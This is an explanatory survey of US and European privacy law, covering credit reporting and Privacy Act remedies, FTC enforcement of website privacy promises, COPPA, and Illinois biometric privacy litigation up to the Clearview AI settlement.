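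Fixed damages can also punish conduct that hurts nobody. An amendment passed in 2003 barred shops from printing more than the last five digits of a customer's card number, or the card's expiry date, on a receipt. Many shops shortened the number but left the date, and customers filed hundreds of lawsuits. Congress later found that none alleged harm to anyone's identity, and that experts agreed a shortened number was enough to prevent fraud. A shop that had wilfully printed the date for 50,000 customers would have owed at least $5 million. In 2008 Congress cancelled this liability for receipts already printed, including those in cases still before the courts.

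In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court also limited such claims by requiring each person who sues in federal court to show a concrete injury. People whose credit reports falsely linked them to a list of suspected terrorists and criminals could sue if the bureau had sent the false alert to a business, but not if the alert had stayed in its own files. Ruth would pass this test because the bank saw the false debt and refused her.

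She is in a weaker position if the bank never sends the notice. Another change in 2003 excluded the section on these notices from the provisions for private lawsuits and left enforcement to government agencies and officials. Ruth's other rights are of little practical use if she doesn't know that a report played a part in the refusal, or which bureau supplied it. A further 2003 amendment lets her ask the nationwide bureaus for free copies of her reports every year, but she would have to think of doing so.

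### The same mistake in a government file

The year after the committee reported, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which applies to federal agencies. It covers records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency looks up by name, number or another personal identifier. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to its work, and must keep it accurate enough to ensure fairness in decisions about people. To implement the ban on secret systems, the Act requires agencies to publish a notice of each system of records in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They must also keep an account of most disclosures outside the agency. An official who wilfully keeps a secret system, or wilfully discloses a record knowing that the law forbids it, commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000.

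An agency generally cannot disclose a record, even to another agency, without the person's written consent. The Act lists exceptions, and the broadest in practice is for a "routine use", meaning one "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The agency describes its own routine uses in the Federal Register and must allow 30 days for comments before adding one. A court can still decide that a use was not compatible. But an agency that wants to share records more widely can often publish a new notice in the Federal Register, which few of the people concerned read, instead of asking for their consent.

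Suppose Ruth's alleged debt is a federal student loan, and the mistake is in a Department of Education file. The department shares the file with a federal hospital as a routine use, and the hospital turns her down for a job. The Act imposes no general duty to tell her that the record counted against her, although it requires notice before some benefits decisions that rely on computer matching. If she suspects the file, she can ask to see it and then ask the department to amend it. The department must acknowledge the amendment request within ten working days and "promptly" correct the record or explain its refusal. If it refuses, she can ask for a review, which should normally take no more than 30 working days.

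According to the Department of Justice's overview of the Act, people must go through both stages before they can sue for an amendment. Once Ruth reaches court, the judge considers the matter afresh instead of deferring to the agency, and can order the correction. So the right to correct a record is enforceable here too. The larger difference is in recovering money for the job she has already lost. She must show that the department's failure was "intentional or willful", and two Supreme Court decisions have limited what she can claim.

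The first case came from a coal miner's claim for black lung benefits. The Department of Labor identified claimants' cases by their Social Security numbers and printed the numbers on hearing notices that it sent to groups of claimants, employers and lawyers. A claimant using the name Buck Doe sued along with six others. The Act makes the government liable for "actual damages" and sets a minimum of $1,000 for a person "entitled to recovery". A trial judge accepted that the disclosure had distressed Doe and awarded him the $1,000. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that he could have the minimum only if he proved some actual damages.

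The majority relied partly on the bill's history. The Senate's version would have allowed "general damages", which a court can award without proof of a specific loss, but Congress removed those words and asked a new commission to study the question. In 1977 the commission recommended allowing general damages of $1,000 to $10,000. Congress had not adopted the recommendation when the Court decided Doe's case 27 years later. Doe received nothing, but the lawsuit did change the department's conduct, because early in the case the government agreed to a court order against printing the numbers on group notices.

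*Doe* left open whether distress could count as actual damages. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, sued after the Social Security Administration gave the Department of Transportation confidential medical information that included his HIV status. He claimed for humiliation, mental anguish and fear of social ostracism, but not for financial loss, according to Justia's *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). The Court ruled against him by five votes to three. It found the phrase "actual damages" ambiguous, and a court may order the government to pay only where Congress has clearly agreed to it. The Court therefore took the phrase to mean proven financial loss, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that Congress had plainly meant to protect people from embarrassment as well as other harm, according to EPIC's *Supreme Court Limits Privacy Act Remedies* (2012).

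Under the two decisions, someone who proves that a wilful breach caused months of distress but no expense gets nothing, though they would be entitled to $1,000 if they proved it had cost them $20. Yet exposure and embarrassment are often the main harm when an agency reveals a medical record. The 1973 committee had wanted damages fixed in advance because people with losses of this kind would otherwise have little reason to sue.

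Ruth's position under the two laws is as follows:

| Ruth's problem | Credit bureau's file | Federal agency's file |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the record counted against her | The bank must tell her and name the bureau | No general duty to tell her |
| Getting an answer | 30 days, or up to 45 if she adds information | Acknowledgement in 10 working days, a "prompt" decision, then a review of about 30 working days |
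| An entry that nobody can verify | The bureau must correct or delete it | No automatic deletion |
| A wilful breach that causes distress but no financial loss | $100 to $1,000, and possibly punitive damages | No money |
| A refusal to correct the record | She can sue for damages | She can sue for an order to correct it |

Both laws apply the same principle about correcting records, and both name the organisation responsible. The credit law is stronger mainly because of its notice requirement, deadline, treatment of unverified entries and fixed damages. Part of the difference arises because a private company lacks the immunity that the government has as a defendant. This comparison covers only legal powers and does not show which kind of file contains fewer mistakes.

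### The OECD guidelines and Europe's regulators

In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich democracies, adopted guidelines on personal data. The guidelines drew on the American reports and aimed to protect privacy and keep data moving between countries. Their eight principles include the ideas on the 1973 list and add that organisations should limit the data they collect and state their purpose by the time they collect it. In *Fair Information Practices* (2025), the privacy consultant Robert Gellman describes these ideas as the basis of many national privacy laws. The OECD kept all eight principles when it revised the guidelines in 2013.

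Under one of the eight, accountability, a "data controller", meaning whoever decides how to use the data, "should be accountable" for following the other seven. The guidelines do not establish a regulator, set a penalty or give individuals a right to sue. They were a recommendation to governments, which had to supply those things in their own laws. If Ruth had only the OECD guidelines, she could quote a principle that entitled her to have the false debt corrected, but would have nowhere to take her complaint.

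European countries did create regulators. In 1973, the year the American committee rejected a licensing agency, Sweden passed a law that required most organisations to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board before keeping computerised files on people. The European Union's Data Protection Directive followed in 1995. In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006), Fred Cate, an American law professor, drew two enforcement principles from the directive: an independent authority must be able to audit systems, investigate complaints and enforce sanctions, and individuals must have legal rights they can pursue before a court or a government agency.

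The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2023 Ireland's authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In Europe, Ruth could complain to a data protection authority without hiring a lawyer or proving a loss. But individuals still depend on the authority having the staff and the will to pursue smaller complaints, a weakness shared by the American agencies that oversee research on people.

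### Notices that nobody reads

Cate's chapter is mainly about what lawmakers and regulators did with the principles, which he criticises. The early lists combined choices for individuals with duties that applied whatever the individual chose, such as keeping data accurate. Cate argues that from the 1990s governments largely reduced the principles to notice and consent, where an organisation describes what it will do with people's data and, in some cases, lets them refuse.

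The FTC's approach to website privacy policies is Cate's chief example. In 1998 the FTC identified notice, choice, access, security and enforcement as five core principles. It warned in *Fair Information Practice Principles* that a code without enforcement is "merely suggestive rather than prescriptive", but two years later it dropped enforcement from the list. Neither version limited what a company could collect, so on Cate's reading a company could gather whatever it liked if its notice was accurate.

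The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law of 1999, had similar faults. It required banks to send customers a privacy notice every year, even if nothing had changed, and let customers refuse some transfers of their data to other companies for marketing. Customers who objected to a bank's other practices could only look for another bank. Cate thinks most people ignore or cannot understand such notices, and that companies bear the cost with no improvement in privacy protection.

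Consent can also be the wrong test. The average American credit file changed four times a day when Cate was writing, so asking permission for each change would be absurd. If people could choose what went into their files, they could remove loans they had failed to repay, and the files would be worthless to lenders. Cate would keep notice and choice where they are useful, but add rules to prevent specific harms and not let companies and customers waive those rules by agreement.

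People worried about consent before the fair information practices existed. A submission to the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, quotes a warning from a few years before the 1973 report that people would not understand consent forms. According to the same warning, the government could in effect force people to agree by making consent a condition of applying for a federal job or subsidy.

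Defenders of the list reply that regulators had abandoned most of it, so the failure of notice and choice does not discredit the rest. When the FTC reviewed its privacy policy in 2009, Cate submitted the 2006 chapter as evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2009), a digital rights advocacy group, told the same inquiry that the FTC's focus on notice, choice and security had reached the limits of its usefulness. Cate and the Center agreed on much of what had gone wrong, but Cate wanted the law to start from the harms it should prevent, while the Center urged the FTC to apply the full set of practices.

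Ruth's case partly supports the defenders. The bureau does not need her permission to hold her file or record a debt. She can remove the false debt because of her rights of access and correction and the bureau's duty of accuracy, which the FTC had neglected by emphasizing notice and choice. Her case also supports Cate, because those rights became effective through specific duties that neither she nor the bureau could waive by ticking a box.

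## Privacy promises on the web and the law against deception, 1995 to 2019

In the mid-1990s, shops, magazines and clubs began collecting personal information through websites, and no general US law governed how they handled it. Neither the Fair Credit Reporting Act nor the Privacy Act applied to a website that sold toys. Officials encouraged companies to set their own rules and publish them. The next two decades were in effect a well-documented trial of voluntary commitments. Researchers counted the promises between 1998 and 2000, and the FTC pursued some of the companies that broke theirs.

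### Why officials relied on promises

In a July 1997 policy paper, the White House argued that the private sector should lead the growth of internet commerce. It said technology was changing so fast that new regulations would probably be out of date by the time they became law. It also warned that needless regulation would raise prices, and said the government had to balance privacy against the free flow of information. President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the paper's principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

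The FTC, which held its first privacy workshop in April 1995, also argued that companies would gain by protecting privacy, because shoppers would buy more from websites they trusted. But customers who read a company's privacy promise cannot see what the company later does with their data, so it may earn their trust without keeping the promise.

Companies also had a political motive. The White House said it would reconsider its policy if self-regulation failed, and *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes early privacy policies as partly an attempt to prevent regulation.

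Some of the promises were specific. In 1999 the internet company AOL said that it did not disclose visitors' names, addresses or telephone numbers to outside companies. The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 80 companies and trade associations, had its members agree to post policies on what they collected, how they used it and what choices people had. Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999) told Congress on the FTC's behalf, in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, that the Alliance did not check whether members complied or penalise those who didn't.

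Seal programmes went further. TRUSTe, a non-profit launched in 1997, let websites display its seal if they followed its standards and accepted monitoring. It planted traceable entries in the sites' databases to check whether they honoured requests to remove people's details. It could call in auditors when it suspected a breach, and refer complaints to the FTC. These programmes had a reviewer and some sanctions, but they covered only companies that volunteered.

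### Counting the promises

In March 1998 forty FTC staff members spent two weeks examining 1,402 commercial websites. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues reported the results to Congress that June. In the main random sample of 674 sites, 92 per cent collected personal information but only 14 per cent disclosed anything about what they did with it. The staff counted almost any statement as a disclosure, including an invitation to join a mailing list and, on children's sites, notices reserving "the right to do whatever we want with the information we collect". The FTC had also asked trade associations for their privacy guidelines and received nine sets for particular industries, only one of which made continued membership depend on following them.

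Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two industry-funded surveys in 1999. The FTC again ran its own surveys in February and March 2000 and reported them in *Privacy Online* (2000). The surveys in both years measured whether sites addressed four of the fair information practices: notice, choice, access and security.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random sample** | 674 consumer sites of all sizes | 361 busy sites | 335 busy sites |
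| Any statement about personal information | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| A privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% |
| All four practices, at least in part | Not comparable | 10% | 20% |
| **Busiest sites** | 111 sites | 100 sites | 91 sites |
| Any statement about personal information | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| A privacy policy | 44% | 81% | 97% |
| All four practices, at least in part | Not comparable | 22% | 42% |

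The jump from 14 to 66 per cent exaggerates the progress. The first random sample included many small firms, while the later ones included only busy sites, which were more likely to have a policy. The rise between 1999 and 2000 and the steady rise among the busiest sites are better evidence. Companies did publish many more promises without a general law requiring them, but they did so while the threat of such a law was growing. The surveys therefore cannot show what companies would have done without that threat.

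The test in 2000 was not hard to pass either. A site received credit for access if it let people update an email address, and for security if it made a single statement about security. The staff generally recorded what sites said, so a site could pass while breaking every promise, or fail while treating its visitors' data well.

They did directly test one practice, the placing of cookies by outside companies. Cookies are small files that can let a company recognise a visitor's browser. An outside company tried to place one at 57 per cent of the randomly chosen sites, and only 22 per cent of those sites told visitors that this might happen. Only 8 per cent of the random sample displayed a privacy seal, and even among those sites, only about half addressed all four practices.

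In 1999 the FTC told Congress that a general online privacy law was "not appropriate at this time". In May 2000 it voted three to two to ask for one. The majority accepted that leading companies had improved, but concluded that voluntary efforts alone would not bring the rest of the market up to their standard. It wanted Congress to require all four practices and let an agency write detailed rules, including on what counted as "reasonable access".

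*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of position unwarranted. *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary* supported some legislation but said that clear and conspicuous notice would be enough in most cases. Congress did not pass the law, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend one and promised more enforcement instead.

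### The exception for children

Congress had already acted on children's data. The 1998 survey found that 89 per cent of 212 children's sites collected personal information from children, while only 1 per cent required a parent's consent first. One site asked children whether they had been given stocks or savings bonds and by whom, and whether their parents owned mutual funds. The site did not tell them to ask a parent before answering.

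The FTC argued that children could not give meaningful consent and asked Congress to put parents in control. Four months later, on 21 October 1998, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act became law. It applies to websites directed at children under 13 and other sites that knowingly collect information from them. With limited exceptions, these sites must notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before collecting a child's information. Parents can see what a site holds about their child and stop further use of it. A site also cannot require a child to disclose more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or receive a prize.

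A children's site cannot avoid these duties by leaving them out of its privacy policy, and the FTC can seek a fine for a first breach. The FTC announced the first fines in April 2001, a year after its regulations took effect, as Long reported in *COPPA Turns One*. It alleged that three websites had collected children's details without parental consent. In 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle charges that the FTC and the state of New York brought under the same law.

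The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act also has a gap. It covers a site for general audiences only if the site knows that a user is under 13, so these sites have a reason not to ask users their age. Many sites banned children under 13, and many children gave a false date of birth.

### From a promise to a fine

For adults, the FTC relied on a much older law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A voluntary privacy promise became enforceable in five steps:

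1. A company publishes a statement about how it treats personal information.
2. It does something that makes the statement false or misleading.
3. The FTC charges it with deception. It must show that the statement was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it was "material", meaning likely to affect their decisions. It need not prove that the company intended to deceive or that anybody lost money.
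4. The company usually settles by accepting a consent order, which imposes binding duties, typically for 20 years, without an admission of fault.
5. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek a civil penalty. In 2019 the maximum was $42,530 for each violation.

A company therefore usually receives an order the first time it breaks a privacy promise, and a fine only the second time. States have similar consumer laws, and some have since used them against AI companies.

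The first case of this kind on the internet was against GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages for more than 1.8 million members. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of GeoCities* (1998), describes a membership form that asked for people's names and email addresses and, optionally, their income, education, occupation and marital status. The form said of the optional details, "We will not share this information with anyone without your permission." According to the complaint, GeoCities disclosed them to other companies, which used them to target advertising at members. It also allegedly promoted a children's club as its own, though outsiders ran the club and kept the children's details.

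GeoCities settled without paying a fine. The final order, issued in February 1999, barred the company from misrepresenting why it collected information and required it to post a prominent privacy notice. GeoCities also had to obtain parents' consent before collecting children's information, and give people the chance to have previously collected details deleted.

Its members would have struggled to get even that much by suing for breach of contract. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued them for breaking their privacy policies. Solove and Hartzog found that these claims failed mainly because the passengers could not prove damages. One court also doubted that a general statement of company policy was a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it. The FTC doesn't have to prove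 damages. It does have to show that a promise few people read was material, but its policy is to presume this when a company makes an express claim.

Facebook's case went through all five steps. In 2011 the FTC charged the company with deceiving users in several ways. For example, when people limited their information to friends, outside apps that those friends used could still get it. The settlement became final in August 2012, again without a fine. Facebook could not misrepresent its privacy controls, and had to get users' express consent before overriding their settings. It also had to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine the programme every two years for 20 years. Myspace, a rival network, agreed to similar assessments the same year, according to Above the Law's *MySpace Settles With FTC Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2012).

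In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of them were included only because a friend had taken it. The FTC investigated and in July 2019 alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, partly by again misleading users about what their friends' apps could see. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and the largest privacy penalty in the world at the time. The settlement also required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it did too little to change how Facebook made money.

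The penalty is strong evidence that breaking an order can be expensive, but much weaker evidence that an order changes what a company does, because the original complaint had already covered friends' apps and the fine came seven years after the order. The outside assessments did not prevent the breach either. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC, hired by Facebook as its assessor, reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

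### A body of law made of settlements

Companies nearly always settled the FTC's privacy cases, so judges decided hardly any of them. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements nevertheless came to work like common law, which courts build up one decision at a time. Lawyers studied each complaint and order to predict what the FTC would object to next, and advised their clients accordingly. A settlement with one company could therefore influence many others that had never dealt with the agency.

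On this view, the FTC did much more than hold companies to the exact words of their privacy policies. General standards, such as a promise of adequate security, became more specific as the FTC listed failings in successive complaints. Some protections became a minimum that companies had to meet regardless of their policies. The FTC also began to hold companies responsible for helping others violate privacy. But it negotiated most of these decisions with the companies it accused.

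The comparison with common law is weakest on that point. A company may settle to avoid a slow, embarrassing trial even if it thinks the FTC is wrong, and the order binds only that company. No judge has to test the FTC's reasoning or explain how it fits with earlier cases. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and Jan Rybnicek argued in 2014 that the case-by-case method had failed and that the agency should issue formal guidelines. Their article was about unfair competition, but it also answered Solove and Hartzog, according to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*.

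Hartzog and Solove returned to the subject when two companies, the hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD, challenged the FTC's authority over data security. In 2015 an appeals court ruled against Wyndham and confirmed that the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do, so a court could not fairly punish LabMD for breaching it. The FTC then began writing more specific requirements into its security orders.

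### Promising less

The FTC told Congress in 2000 that it generally lacked the power to make websites adopt a privacy policy or follow the fair information practices. In theory it could write general rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but Szoka (2014) explains that it had abandoned that power after Congress added procedural hurdles in 1980. That left it to enforce the promises companies chose to make, and companies could limit those promises in several ways.

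The simplest way for a website to avoid a deception charge was to say nothing about privacy. In 1998 the FTC's staff found a medical clinic whose website asked people to describe their health problems and name their insurer, but did not mention what it would do with the answers. The clinic had made no promise it could be accused of breaking, unlike GeoCities, which faced a deception charge over its promise about less sensitive details. In 2004 a California law began requiring commercial websites that collected Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, but it did not require the policy to promise strong protections.

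A company could also promise very little, or make a promise and then qualify it in the details. In one policy that FTC staff read in 2000, a site said it did not sell or rent users' information to anyone, then listed many circumstances in which it might give the information to business partners and sponsors. Another company said it would "do our best" to honour requests for no more email. The FTC could sometimes treat a buried disclosure as deception. In 2009 it charged Sears, a chain of department stores, over software that customers had agreed to install for $10. Sears told them the software would track their "online browsing", but disclosed only in a long licence agreement that it also recorded details from online bank statements and prescription records. But the FTC had no false statement to challenge if a company admitted plainly, near the top of its policy, that it sold personal information.

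Finally, a company could change its promise, and many of the policies in the 2000 survey reserved the right to do so at any time. The FTC responded by protecting information people had already handed over. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' details without their consent. It rented them out anyway, then rewrote its policy to permit this and applied the new version to existing customers. In 2004 it settled with the FTC and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. Gateway could still rent out the details of future customers if it changed the policy before collecting them.

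## Biometric privacy statutes in Illinois, Texas and Washington, 2008 to 2026

The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which Illinois passed in 2008, sets out what a business must do before it scans somebody's fingerprint or face, and lets that person sue if the business skips a step. These duties don't depend on what a company has promised, so it cannot escape them by publishing no privacy policy, as many websites could under the law against deception. Texas and Washington imposed similar duties but left enforcement to their attorneys general. The three laws therefore allow a rough comparison between private lawsuits and public enforcement.

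### Pay By Touch and its customers' fingerprints

In the mid-2000s, a company called Pay By Touch let American shoppers pay without cash or a card. Customers registered a fingerprint, linked it to a bank account and pressed a finger on a scanner at the till. By 2006, a Cub Foods supermarket in Loves Park, Illinois, was taking payment this way. According to MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles*, the idea for the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) came from an American Civil Liberties Union employee in Illinois who noticed a similar offer at a local supermarket.

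Pay By Touch filed for bankruptcy in December 2007. It owned a database of fingerprints, which the bankruptcy court could sell to raise money for creditors. On 30 May 2008 Representative Kathy Ryg, who sponsored the biometric privacy bill in the Illinois House, told members that customers were wondering what would become of their biometric and financial data. The House passed the bill that day, and it became law on 3 October.

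According to the findings at the start of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, legislators treated biometric data differently because people cannot change a fingerprint as they can a stolen Social Security number. Legislators also had a commercial motive, because they believed worried customers were avoiding finger-scan payments.

An earlier version of the bill covered public agencies as well as companies (summary in Plural Policy, *SB 2400*, 2008). The final Act exempted state and local government and created a 27-member committee to study how agencies handled biometric data. The committee had to report before 1 January 2009, less than three months after the Act took effect, and the section that created it expired on that date.

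### Six duties at a time clock

Suppose a warehouse in Joliet, Illinois, installs a clock that scans workers' fingers when they arrive and leave. BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Under the current text, which the Illinois General Assembly last amended in 2024, the warehouse has six duties:

1. It must publish a written policy with a schedule for keeping and destroying the data. It must destroy a worker's print once the print has served its purpose, or within three years of the worker's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
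2. Before it collects a print, it must tell the worker in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long.
3. It must also obtain a written release first. An electronic signature is enough, and an employer can make signing a condition of the job.
4. It may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the print.
5. It may pass the print to somebody else, such as a payroll firm, only if the worker consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the worker asked for, the law requires it, or a court has issued a warrant or subpoena.
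6. It must protect the print with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as Social Security numbers.

An outsider can check much of this without seeing the company's computers, by finding out whether a published policy or a signed release exists. Only the duty to take "reasonable" care is open-ended, and even there a court can measure the company's conduct against the second half of the duty.

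A company must obtain the release before the scan, just as a researcher must obtain a review board's approval before a study. But nobody independent judges whether the scanning is a good idea, and a worker who needs the wages will probably sign, which is a familiar weakness of consent. In evidence published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee recommended that newer laws stop companies from refusing service to people who withhold consent. The ban on selling biometric data protects people more reliably because it applies even if they agree to the sale.

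A worker who wins in court can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if these are greater. The court can also order the company to pay the worker's legal costs and change its practices. The fixed sums are higher than those in credit reporting law, and they cover negligence too. The ACLU of Illinois' *SB 2400*, a short summary of the Act, describes the sums for negligence as "minimal penalties", but it was written before anyone had multiplied them by the number of times a worker clocks in.

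### A thumbprint on a school trip

The Act was little used at first. Its first prominent class actions, against Facebook and the photo service Shutterfly, came in 2015, almost seven years after it took effect. The courts then had to decide who was "aggrieved" by a violation and could therefore sue.

In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass for Six Flags Great America, an amusement park north of Chicago. When he arrived on a school trip, staff scanned his thumb to complete the registration. According to the complaint, the park gave the family no written notice and obtained no release. Alexander never went back, but the park kept his thumbprint. Rosenbach sued on his behalf without alleging that anyone had stolen or misused it.

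Six Flags replied that a breach of the Act alone was not enough. The Internet Association (2018), which represented technology companies, supported Six Flags, arguing that the law required a real injury. An appeals court agreed with Six Flags and called the breach "technical". In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court's decision. Chief Justice Karmeier (2019) reasoned in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* that Illinois law had treated people as aggrieved for more than a century when somebody invaded their legal rights. Alexander had a right to control his biometric data, and the park had allegedly taken that control from him.

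The court also noted that private suits were the Act's only means of enforcement, so the opposite ruling would have made people wait for an injury that might be impossible to undo before suing. The US Supreme Court later required a concrete injury for suits in federal court, as the credit reporting cases showed, but BIPA also lets people sue in Illinois courts, which do not have to follow that limit.

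After *Rosenbach*, suits surged. Most involved familiar devices such as fingerprint time clocks and door locks, according to Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers*. Ferrero (2025) put the total since 2018 at several thousand.

### Facebook's settlement and the BNSF verdict

The case against Facebook concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature that measured the faces in users' photographs, stored a template for each person it recognised, and suggested that person's name when they appeared in a new picture. Illinois users argued that Facebook had never obtained written releases for the templates.

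In January 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million to settle the case. The judge, James Donato, questioned whether that was enough, and the company raised its offer to $650 million, which he approved in February 2021. About 6.9 million people were eligible, and nearly 1.6 million claimed, for at least $345 each. The users' lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 per cent of the settlement. At the Act's lower rate of $1,000 a person, Facebook would have owed the 6.9 million people $6.9 billion, more than ten times what it agreed to pay. But the judge could not have awarded that sum without a trial, which the users might have lost.

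Other technology companies settled for smaller amounts: Google paid $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million.

The first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict was against BNSF, a freight railway. Richard Rogers, a lorry driver, had scanned his fingerprints to enter its yards in Illinois, and sued on behalf of other drivers who had done the same. BNSF blamed the contractor that ran the gates. In October 2022 the jury found that the railway had recklessly or intentionally violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each driver. The judge multiplied:

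45,600 violations × $5,000 = $228 million

If the jury had found only negligence, the same count would have produced $45.6 million. The calculation did not account for whether the drivers had lost anything or how large an award would be needed to make BNSF obey the law.

In June 2023 the judge threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages, because the Illinois Supreme Court had since indicated that courts could award less than the fixed sums. BNSF settled for $75 million, about $1,640 a driver before legal fees.

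### White Castle and the price of each scan

The BNSF jury had counted violations by driver. In a case against White Castle, a hamburger chain, the Illinois Supreme Court considered whether to count them by scan. According to Quimbee's *Cothron v. White Castle Systems, Inc*, the company began requiring staff in 2004 to scan their fingerprints to use its computers and see their pay stubs, and sent the prints to an outside firm for checking. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, gave consent only in 2018 and sued that year.

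The dispute was initially about whether Cothron had sued too late. White Castle argued that any violation occurred at the first scan after the Act took effect in 2008, so the deadline had passed. Cothron replied that every scan was a new violation. In February 2023 the court agreed with Cothron by four votes to three, holding that a new claim arose each time a company collected or transmitted a print without consent (Illinois State Bar Association, *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, 2023). The dissenters argued that an employee loses control of a fingerprint only once, when the company first obtains it.

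White Castle warned that damages for as many as 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion. At $1,000 per violation, that would be nearly 1,800 violations per employee, which a few years of daily scans could produce. The majority accepted that the legislature had probably not meant to destroy businesses. It noted that the Act allows courts to award damages but does not require them to, and it invited legislators to clarify the law. White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million. The possibility of a $17 billion award gave workers' lawyers a powerful bargaining position, although the company was never realistically expected to pay that much.

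The Illinois House passed an amendment in May 2024 (Miller, 2024, *It's just a bill*), and the governor signed it on 2 August. A company that repeatedly collects the same print from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

### One worker, 1,000 scans

Suppose Marcus works 500 shifts at the Joliet warehouse and scans his finger at the start and end of each one. The warehouse never gave him written notice or obtained a release, and he sues within the five years Illinois law allows. The table shows the most he could recover in fixed damages for the missing notice and release, first for the scans alone and then if the warehouse also sent every scan to the same payroll firm without his consent.

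| Breach | Counting every scan | Under the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scans, negligent | 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 million | $1,000 |
| 1,000 scans, reckless or intentional | 1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million | $5,000 |
| 1,000 scans and 1,000 disclosures, negligent | 2,000 × $1,000 = $2 million | $2,000 |
| 1,000 scans and 1,000 disclosures, reckless or intentional | 2,000 × $5,000 = $10 million | $10,000 |

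In the last two rows, collection and disclosure count as separate violations, and each allows one recovery. All the figures are maximums, because courts can award less. If the warehouse negligently scanned 200 workers as often as it scanned Marcus, its maximum liability for the scans would fall from $200 million to $200,000.

The amendment also gives a company that discovers its mistake early less reason to stop. Under the old count, every extra scan could add $1,000 in damages, but repeat scans now add nothing. A court may still order the company to stop, and continuing deliberately could raise the damages from $1,000 to $5,000.

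Workers with older claims made a similar argument when they asked the courts not to apply the amendment to them. One was Reginald Clay, a lorry driver who said the Union Pacific railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. Business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sought to support the railway in court.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled for the companies. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Chief Judge Brennan (2026) explained that Illinois courts apply a new law to pending cases if it changes only the remedy, but not if it changes people's duties. Legislators had rewritten the section on damages but not the section on notice and consent, so the amendment covered scans from before August 2024 if the case was still pending then. Brennan accepted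 that smaller damages affect how companies behave, but replied that this is true of every change to a remedy.

The federal court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and the Illinois court could still disagree. Lawyers nevertheless expected the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

### Clearview AI and a defendant that could not pay

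Marcus knew that he was putting his finger on a scanner, but Clearview AI measured people's faces without their knowledge. The company copied photographs from public websites, used AI to turn each face into a set of measurements, and let customers search the results. Someone with a picture of a stranger could find other pictures of that person, with links to the source pages, and often learn the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

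After The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, people sued the company under BIPA and other state laws. Clearview ended its contracts with private customers in Illinois that May, hoping to avoid an injunction and large damages. In May 2022 it settled a separate case with the ACLU. The resulting court order permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with BIPA, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out.

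How much the settlement changed is debatable. The Record reported that Clearview's lawyer said it did not require "any material change in the company's business model". By then Clearview's customers were government agencies and their contractors, and the settlement left that business largely intact. But private companies had been among its original customers, and it could no longer sell to them freely.

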